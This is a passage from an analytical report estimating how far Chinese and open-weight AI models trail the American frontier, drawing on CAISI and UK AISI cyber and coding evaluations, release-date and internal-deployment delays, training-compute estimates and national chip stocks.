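The cyber lag was shorter, at only a few months, despite a large gap in scores, because the American frontier in cyber had advanced sharply in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of CTF-Archive, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built to measure how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, it scored 21 per cent, against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview.

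Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; Opus 4.8 was then less than three weeks old. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker there than even Opus 4.6. In this case the model also trailed on a public test, SWE-Bench Verified, where it scored 75 per cent against 87 for Opus 4.8.

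CAISI's July figure was two months lower than its May figure, but this does not show that China gained two months, because the benchmarks had changed. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks on which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench. On PortBench, which stayed in the suite, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4. The advance commitment that CAISI made in May protects comparisons within one evaluation, but not between evaluations that use different suites.

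### The British cyber tests

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, measures a narrower gap, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in cybersecurity. It measures this because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The lag is therefore the time defenders have before today's best abilities become available without safeguards.

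UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. The institute's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, with five attempts at each task. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

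V4's results varied even more. It matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the short tasks. In the long simulation it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. V4's lag in the simulation is above the top of the institute's published range.

| Source of the estimate | Kind of task | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
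| CAISI, from DeepSeek's results | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek | Standard reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five domains | about 8 months |

UK AISI considers the simulations the weaker evidence, because it has few of them and because a model that stalls may lack either cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Other figures from the institute are similar. In *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026), Figueiredo reported that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, put the gap at perhaps five to seven months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for open models in general, but UK AISI took that range from external data, so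 it is not an independent check.

Part of the fall in the lag from the earlier range of six to ten months may simply reflect faster progress, as in the example of Alder and Birch. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. At the slower pace, a lag of eight months (the middle of the old range) means that the leader can handle tasks twice as long as the follower can. At the faster pace, a lag of 5.5 months (the middle of the new range) means tasks 2.2 times as long, a slightly wider gap. But the faster estimate covers the period since late 2024. If that pace already held throughout 2025, the old lag meant tasks 3.3 times as long, and open models did narrow the gap.

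### Kimi K3 and its successor

A week after Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, while leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent. The American models reached the most severe outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

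In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole sequence in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, which averaged step 11 and scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench. (CAISI had reported 21 per cent for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, which shows that repeating a test can shift a score by a few points.) *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern on the firm's own tasks. Kimi K3 was a marked improvement on GLM-5.2 but produced no verified solution on the hardest set.

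The joint study gives no lag in months, and one cannot be calculated from the scores of 32 and 76 alone. CAISI's earlier results suggest a rough lower limit of three months. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, so the American frontier had passed Kimi K3's level by April, at least three months before Kimi K3 came out. It is not clear from these scores how much earlier that happened. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker on these tests than its strong results on general benchmarks would imply.

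On 8 December, UK AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the next model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, about six months earlier, and the institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

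The lag again depends on which dates are used. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and published its parameters in November, five months after Mythos 5. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as a frontier model from six months ago, counting to the publication of the test. Five months is the right figure for UK AISI's purpose because outsiders cannot remove a model's safeguards until they have its parameters.

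### Objections to the testers and their methods

CAISI is part of the US government, and the United States is one of the competitors. When CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes the centre as a key element in its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. A tester with that mission could produce a slanted result without being dishonest, for example by designing tasks that suit American models or by looking harder for a fault in the set-up when an American model does badly.

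CAISI's main reply is that it committed itself to the V4 suite in advance. This prevented it from picking benchmarks after seeing the results, but the suite could still favour known American strengths, because CAISI had tested earlier models and knew that Chinese ones were weak in cyber. CAISI does publish findings that its government cannot have welcomed. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 per cent less to run than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, but in May 2026 it found V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Its estimate that GLM-5.2 lags by four months in cyber also agrees with UK AISI's result on a different set of tasks. This is weaker evidence than agreement with a Chinese or neutral laboratory would be, because Britain is an American ally and the two bodies work together.

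Keeping PortBench's tasks private protects the test from contamination, but it also means that nobody outside CAISI can check whether the tasks are sensible or the scoring is fair. In May CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench and of its statistical method. Its July assessment described PortBench in a short paragraph that identifies the kind of task it contains but gives no examples. The other two influential benchmarks are easier to check, because ARC-AGI-2 is run by an outside foundation and CTF-Archive, where V4 was furthest behind, draws on a public platform.

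CAISI's held-out tasks are also better protected from Chinese developers than from American ones. CAISI downloaded V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them on servers it controlled, so their developers never received the tasks. It had to send the same tasks over the internet to test the closed American models. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are only semi-private because a limited number of third parties may have seen them. CAISI considers both of its held-out tests uncontaminated, and there is no sign that an American developer trained on them, but the risk of contamination grows each time CAISI reuses the tasks.

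The testers largely concede that a small number of benchmarks drive the results. They describe the joint study as preliminary and warn that Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wider margin of error than other models' because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot had not yet released the model's parameters, and the way it hosted the model limited what the testers could run. V4's score on CTF-Archive, which may carry a fifth of the weight in the May result, is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

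### Whether foreign models got a fair chance

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model by choosing the right instructions, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Testers know the American models well and have worked with their developers. If they elicit less of an unfamiliar Chinese model's ability, they will overstate how far it lags behind the American ones.

The way a test is run can change the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower until CAISI used a special instruction from Z.ai on how to lay out its answer. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 scored 80.6 per cent in DeepSeek's own test and 74 in CAISI's, while Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 in DeepSeek's table and 79 in CAISI's. The American model's lead on the same public tasks was therefore 0.2 points in DeepSeek's figures and five points in CAISI's. CAISI says that its scores on this benchmark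 tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and budgets.

CAISI tries to limit the problem by running each model with the settings its developer recommends. It also tries to reproduce some of the developer's published results, and it succeeded with V4 on GPQA and with GLM-5.2 on GPQA and a mathematics test. These are question-and-answer tests, so matching the published results is only weak evidence that V4 worked properly as an agent. All models used the same simple agent software and the same budget, which makes the comparison even but disadvantages a model that was trained with other tools or needs more text to reach an answer. UK AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

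The scores give some idea of how much elicitation could matter. To reach Opus 4.6's level, V4 would need another 199 points, or about three times the odds of success on every task. It would have to succeed three times in four on a task it now solves half the time. The discrepancy on SWE-Bench Verified is much smaller, at 66 points, or about one and a half times the odds. American models gained 460 points in the eight months or so between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 66 points correspond to a little over a month of progress. If elicitation effects on the other benchmarks are of that size, V4's true lag was nearer seven months than eight. The lag would fall to two months only if the effects were far larger, perhaps on PortBench and CTF-Archive, where long runs leave more room for things to go wrong.

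CAISI and UK AISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so that refusals would not lower the scores. This is the right choice for measuring ability, but it means that the American scores are for models the public cannot use, while Kimi K3's are for one that anyone could soon download. For an ordinary customer seeking cyber help, the lead of closed American models over open Chinese ones is therefore smaller than the published figures suggest, and there may be no lead at all.

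When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it announced that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). UK AISI compared the model as released with a version of Mythos 5 whose safeguards had been disabled, and the two performed equally well. If Moonshot's reduction had any effect, the company could have built a model more capable of cyberattacks than the one tested, and a lag of four or five months overstates how far behind it was.

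## Release dates and the models that stay inside the laboratories

Nearly every published lag is the difference between two release dates. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well as the open one, which puts GLM-5.2 behind GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* repeats the subtraction at intervals of five percentage points on each benchmark. Epoch AI also calculates the open-weight gap from release dates, which it treats as known without error.

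The dates are indeed known, but both developers had their models before then. If "delay" means the time between having a working model and releasing it, then

true lag = published lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose Birch's published lag behind Alder is eight months. If Alder holds its models back for four months before release and Birch for one, the true lag is eleven months. If Alder's delay is still four months but Birch's is six, the true lag is six months. If the two delays are equal, whatever their length, the true lag is the published eight months.

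A change in how long a developer waits to release its models can also look like a change in its lead. If Alder starts holding its models for three months instead of one, its lead measured by release dates shrinks by two months, although neither company has become better or worse at building models.

### Why release and capability come apart

Safety testing is the best-documented cause of delay. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

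Other delays are commercial. A very large model may cost too much to sell, and rivals can train on its answers once it is public. For both reasons, one participant in the study expected developers to keep their largest models in-house and sell cheaper models distilled from them. scaling01 thinks Claude Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Claude Mythos Preview.

Legal risk can also affect when models are released. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because they did not know what the US government would let them release. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Epoch AI, however, dates the release of Fable 5 to 9 June, so even a "known" release date can be debatable.

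The wish to appear ahead has the opposite effect, leading developers to announce models before they can sell them or to ship them unfinished. thezvi argues that DeepSeek shipped R1 in January 2025 as soon as it was viable, which made the company look less far behind than it was. DeepSeek's paper listed faults that the company had not had time to fix, and an update in May fixed them. Developers can also time releases to take advantage of events. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after a new US government restriction, though that may be a coincidence.

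### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced o3, with benchmark results, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, o3 was the first American model to outscore each of the three Chinese models below, so their lags depend on which date one uses.

| Chinese model | Released | Lag from o3's release | Lag from o3's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 3.3 months | 7.1 months |
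| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 months | 10.5 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 months | 11.4 months |

The earlier date does not lengthen every lag. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, between the two dates, but its lag stays the same because OpenAI's o1 had already passed its score. However, R1's score gap grows from 3.0 points to 7.3 if the frontier includes o3.

The announcement date is better for judging who had the ability first, and the release date for judging when customers could use it. Neither is quite right. The December version may not have been the same model as the April one, and counting from December credits OpenAI with an unreleased model while counting only released models for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The table's last column is therefore an upper estimate.

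External safety testing accounts for little of the four months. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers have published. For o3, OpenAI reports 15 days, and METR, an independent evaluation group, reports three weeks. Outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining three months OpenAI spent on internal safety work, on making the model cheaper to run, or on waiting for a good moment to release it.

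### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic documented the timing of Claude Mythos Preview unusually well. According to its *System Card* (2026), staff got an early version on 24 February, only after a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, the company's first such review before wide internal use. On 7 April, Anthropic released the model for defensive cybersecurity to selected partners that maintain important software. It withheld the model from everyone else because of its ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic's published safety policy did not require this restriction, so nobody could have predicted the delay by reading the policy.

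An estimator can count from February, count from April, or leave the model out because the public never got access to it. Epoch AI's September data omit it. scaling01 used 7 April, partly because the February version may have differed from the April one and partly because nobody knows when rival models became available to their developers' staff. That is sensible if the aim is to treat every company alike.

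scaling01's forecast that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level on 23 December 2026 shows how much the choice matters. That date is 8.6 months after the announcement and about ten months after Anthropic's staff got access. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview, on 23 April, and counting from then gives eight months. Counting from Fable 5, the first Anthropic model at that level in Epoch AI's data, gives six and a half. The forecast for Moonshot is identical in all four cases.

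Mythos Preview also gives a rare measurement of how far an internal model can be ahead of public ones. On 24 February, Anthropic's best released model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored six points below scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. At the recent pace, six points is about five months of progress. The public then waited two months for OpenAI to release a model of that level and three and a half months for Anthropic to do so. The estimate has a 90 per cent interval from 158 to 166, so the lead over Opus 4.6 could have been from under three months of progress to more than nine. The February version may also have been weaker than the one Anthropic tested for its system card.

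### How long developers keep their models

Most documented delays are shorter. The table combines miclchen's dates for the first outside access to each model with Epoch AI's release dates. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

| Model | First documented outside access | Released | Delay of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024, METR | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
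| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025, METR | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025, UK AISI | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025, UK AISI | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026, Apollo Research | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026, SecureBio | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |

These are minimum delays, since a developer has a model before it sends a version to testers. miclchen compiled the list of delays with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the entries. The list also leaves out every model whose developer disclosed no testing period. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models that companies appear to have used internally before release, but gives no dates.

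A typical American delay is therefore probably one to three months, with GPT-4 and o3 above that range. It could grow if developers follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, longer than several of the testers in the table had. Published American leads would then shrink by a few weeks while the true leads stayed the same. The delay could also grow if companies withhold models that can do AI research, as half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interview study expected. Only a fifth expected public release.

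Evidence about Chinese developers is thinner, but most of it suggests short delays. thezvi notes that Kimi K3's training data reportedly run to early 2026, which leaves about half a year for the rest of the training, all testing and the July release. Moonshot did not submit the model for the White House's voluntary 30-day review. In ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, said the company had to catch up with the best closed models before it could turn to problems such as users' emotional dependence on AI. The Cognitive Revolution reposted the interview as *China's AI Upstarts*, with a subtitle saying that Z.ai ships "in hours". This also suggests short delays, though a podcast subtitle is poor evidence of how long a company tests its models.

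There are also signs of longer delays. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good private models, and that Americans would be foolish to assume otherwise. By late 2026 Chinese companies had become slower to publish their models' parameters. Moonshot waited a month to publish those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the programmer Simon Willison reported in November that Z.ai had launched GLM 5.4 with a promise to publish its parameters later. Such a wait lengthens the open-weight lag but is weak evidence about China's ability, since the company already had the model and was selling it.

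Release dates probably understate the American lead. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to it. If American companies delay release by one to three months and Chinese companies by a few weeks, the correction is between zero and a little over two months. Epoch AI's average of seven months would then become seven to nine. The figure for Chinese delays is close to a guess, and one strong unreleased model in Beijing or Hangzhou would make the correction wrong.

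scaling01 goes further and attributes Kimi K3's apparent catch-up mainly to American companies holding back their best models. Had they released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which had presumably finished training, nobody would have spoken of a catch-up. That may be right, but it was speculation about models that scaling01 had not seen.

### Leads between companies

Release delays can change which company appears to be ahead. On 7 April 2026, OpenAI's best released model was 3.6 points ahead of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic was two to four months behind, depending on whether Opus 4.6's near-tie with GPT-5.2 Pro counts as a match. With Mythos Preview included, Anthropic was about two months ahead. But OpenAI also had an unreleased model, GPT-5.5, which SecureBio had begun testing five days earlier.

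The next table gives each company's position on 1 September 2026, calculated from Epoch AI's data. The lag is the time since a competitor first released a model with a higher score. The last column gives the lag at both ends of the company's 90 per cent interval, with competitors' scores held fixed.

| Company | Best released model | Score | 90% interval | Lag | Range of lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
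| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | none | 0–4.3 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 2.8 months | 0–2.8 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 5.9 months | 4.3–8.7 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5.9 months | 4.3–6.8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 6.8 months | 5.9–8.7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6.8 months | 5.9–8.7 months |

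OpenAI's lag of 2.8 months rests on a difference of 0.8 points between two scores whose intervals are about six points wide. Under the one-point allowance that Epoch AI uses for China, the lag would be zero. The data are too imprecise to show whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead, or to rank Google, xAI, Meta and Moonshot with any confidence. They do support a gap between the top two and the rest, because Google's interval barely overlaps Anthropic's, and xAI's and Meta's don't overlap Anthropic's at all. The "American lead" on this index was therefore a lead by two companies, and Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the front than Moonshot was.

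Company lags also swing more than national ones, because one company releases models less often than a whole country does. Google held first place for 16 days in spring 2025 and for 23 days late that year. By 13 August 2026 it was eight months behind, and then the release of Gemini 3.7 Flash cut the lag to 5.3 months in a day. Every Gemini model Google had released since February belonged to its smaller Flash line, so some of the eight-month lag may reflect the size of the models Google chose to release.

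Estimates of growth rates change just as easily. scaling01 found that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18.1 without it, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. On the Artificial Analysis index, the two companies had almost the same trajectory.

In November the lead changed within days. Epoch AI reported in its 11 November newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had scored 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the trend rate, five points is a little over four months of progress. If these scores were as uncertain as the September ones and their errors were independent, the true difference was between about one and nine points, or between less than one month and almost eight months of progress. On 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

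OpenAI must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra, or something close to it, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, since it did not do four months of research in eight days. The four-month figure fairly described the two companies' products on 9 November, but it was a poor guide to how long Anthropic could have paused and stayed in front. Estimating that would require knowing what OpenAI had in testing.

### What disclosure could fix

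Knowing when each model finished training or entered internal use, and how the best internal models score, would remove most of this error on the American side. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosing something close to those scores. Developers would report how the models they use internally score on a few public benchmarks, at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The scores would be at most three months old, equivalent to about 3.5 points of progress on Epoch AI's index.

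Their list of example disclosures omits the date training ended. They warn that news of a training run long before release is sensitive business information. Publishing the date after release, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, would reveal much less, and an estimator could use it directly in the formula for the true lag.

Current law does not require developers to disclose either fact. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers must disclose about internal models or make public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear, so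 a system in daily use inside a company could escape the rules. The main argument for disclosure has been safety rather than measurement. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objected to secret development because it exposes people to risks without their knowledge or consent.

Charnock and colleagues worry that if companies publish their internal progress, rivals who see one shift computing power to internal research may speed up their own. They would instead send such details privately to regulators or auditors. Governments would then know the true American delay, while the public would go on comparing release dates.

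Disclosure would also be one-sided. thezvi expects Moonshot to ignore the Californian and European rules in practice, and expects neither authority to enforce them for now. If only the American delay is known, the formula gives an upper limit on the true lag, equal to the published lag plus the American delay. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, measured against o3, that limit would be at least 7.1 months. The true lag would be shorter than the limit by however long Alibaba had the model before July 2025.

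## Estimates from chips, training compute and research papers

A company can hide an unreleased model more easily than the computers that trained it. AI chips pass through customs, data centres show up in satellite images, and listed companies report what they spend. Some analysts therefore estimate leads from the resources used to build AI instead of from how well the models perform. This method gives much longer lags. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, was about half a year behind the American frontier in capability but nearly two years behind in training compute.

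### Estimating a training run from outside

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and training on it takes another four. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion per token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10^24.

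If the developer has published neither number, the estimator can count chips:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs, according to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, so at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation these figures imply a total of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^25.

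DeepSeek also published the chip time for DeepSeek-V3, so the two methods can be checked against each other. The results agree if utilisation was about a third. This check isn't possible for closed models. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The highest combination gives 4.6 times as much chip time as the lowest, not counting uncertainty about utilisation.

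When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. Such an estimate is useless for checking a capability lag measured from the same scores. Epoch AI excludes these estimates when it studies how compute relates to benchmark scores.

Epoch AI labels each estimate according to its 90 per cent range. The last column of the table below shows how much an error of that size would change a lag, at the current growth rate of training compute.

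| Label | True value may differ by a factor of | Shift in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 8 months |
| Likely | 10 | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31 | 26 months |

The labels are also judgements. Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, but its data file labels the same model "likely".

### From compute to time

Training compute grows by multiplication, so converting a ratio into time requires logarithms:

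lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations and training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10^24, a ratio of about 17. It rates the first estimate "speculative" and the second "confident". The lag is the time frontier training compute takes to grow by that ratio. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended a growth factor of four to five a year, and at 4.5 the lag is 23 months. Epoch AI's current figure, updated in November 2026, is five times a year since 2020, which gives 21 months. Its 90 per cent range for the growth factor, four to six, gives 19 to 25 months.

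The compute figures are a much larger source of error. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, their labels imply a range for DeepSeek from half a year ahead to four years behind.

The lag also depends on which model is taken as the leader. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, took 5 × 10^26 operations. Measured against Grok 4, DeepSeek's lag is three years, although Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index. Another method, which needs no growth rate, is to look up when an American model first used as much compute as V3.2-Exp. GPT-4 had used over five times as much by March 2023, so by this method the gap in compute was at least two and a half years. The formula gives a shorter lag for GPT-5 because GPT-5's training compute was well below the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but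 GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text.

### Why the capability lag is shorter

The formula treats a follower as if it were repeating the leader's old training runs with the leader's old methods. But methods improve, and a follower that starts later can use the better ones. Suppose that each year everyone needs only a third as much compute for the same result. The leader's effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, then grows 15 times a year instead of five. A 17-fold disadvantage becomes a lag of

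ln 17 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.05 years

or about 13 months. Shared progress in algorithms would therefore explain over half of the difference between 21 months and six.

That leaves a factor of about 4.5 to explain. DeepSeek may have got more from each operation than OpenAI did, through better engineering or distillation. The engineering includes sparse designs, which use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that these designs gave DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 about twice the effective compute of GPT-4.5 for the same raw compute, but that both models may have lost a similar factor by training too long for their size. The simplest explanation is that the GPT-5 estimate is wrong, since it is speculative and could easily be off by that much.

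Other pairs of models suggest that the difference is not only estimation error. xAI trained Grok 3 with about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, but Grok 3 scored only 2.2 points higher than the March 2025 version of V3 in Epoch AI's December 2025 data. The conclusion would hold even if the estimate of Grok 3's compute were ten times too high. In the same data, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored more than five points below two Chinese models of similar compute, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Kimi K2 Thinking. But OpenAI designed the model to run on a single chip, so its score is a poor guide to what the company could do with that much compute.

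### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Training compute can also be measured by its cost, and in early 2025 people used one such figure to argue about the whole American lead. DeepSeek's paper on V3 gives the cost of training as $5.576 million. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, explained in testimony to Congress that this is 2,788,000 chip-hours at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. It covers the final, successful run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it. The figure was accurate, but many commentators took it as proof that a developer no longer needs large numbers of advanced chips.

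That reading compares DeepSeek's final training run with other companies' total spending. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion, roughly 900 times DeepSeek's figure. Most of OpenAI's computing power that year went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

A fairer comparison is with GPT-4's final run. The leaked figures imply that it took about 57 million A100-hours. The H100, the A100's successor, does about three times as much training per hour, so the run would have taken 19 million H100-hours and cost $38 million at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour. V3 cost about a seventh of that 21 months later, and was the better model. This is a large gain in efficiency, but if the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two thirds a year, the cost of merely matching GPT-4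 would have fallen by about as much over the same period. Allen saw some merit in the argument that DeepSeek's success reflected badly on export controls, but rejected the claim that developers no longer needed large numbers of chips.

### How many chips each country has

Experiments, training runs and customer use all draw on the same chips, so a country's total stock may be a better measure than the compute used in any single training run. Analysts usually express this stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated computing power. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and about 16 million were probably in operation.

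Estimates of China's share of AI computing power depend on what is counted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers large computing clusters and gives the United States 75 per cent and China 15. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner and puts Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Google alone owned about 25 per cent. A newer estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to trace where chips ended up. It gives the United States 72 per cent of the computing power since 2022 and China about 10, including chips made in China. If the American stock grows as fast as chip sales, at 2.5 times a year, this sevenfold gap puts China a little over two years behind.

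An official Chinese figure provides a partial check on Epoch AI's 5 per cent. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data from a Chinese industry conference that put the country's AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. The research firm IDC projected 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year, or just over a million H100s, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The agreement may be partly luck, since the Chinese figure could include smuggled chips.

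| Source of Chinese computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, to end of 2025 | 1 to 1.2 million | not stated |
| Smuggled chips, to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Rented from foreign clouds | none | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | at most 6% of Nvidia's |

The smuggling estimate is from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses two methods. On the export side, it adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and corrects for undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by their likely sales. The export side gives a median of 530,000 and the Chinese side 700,000. The result depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected,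 with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the documented diversions, so one more discovery of that size would change the estimate.

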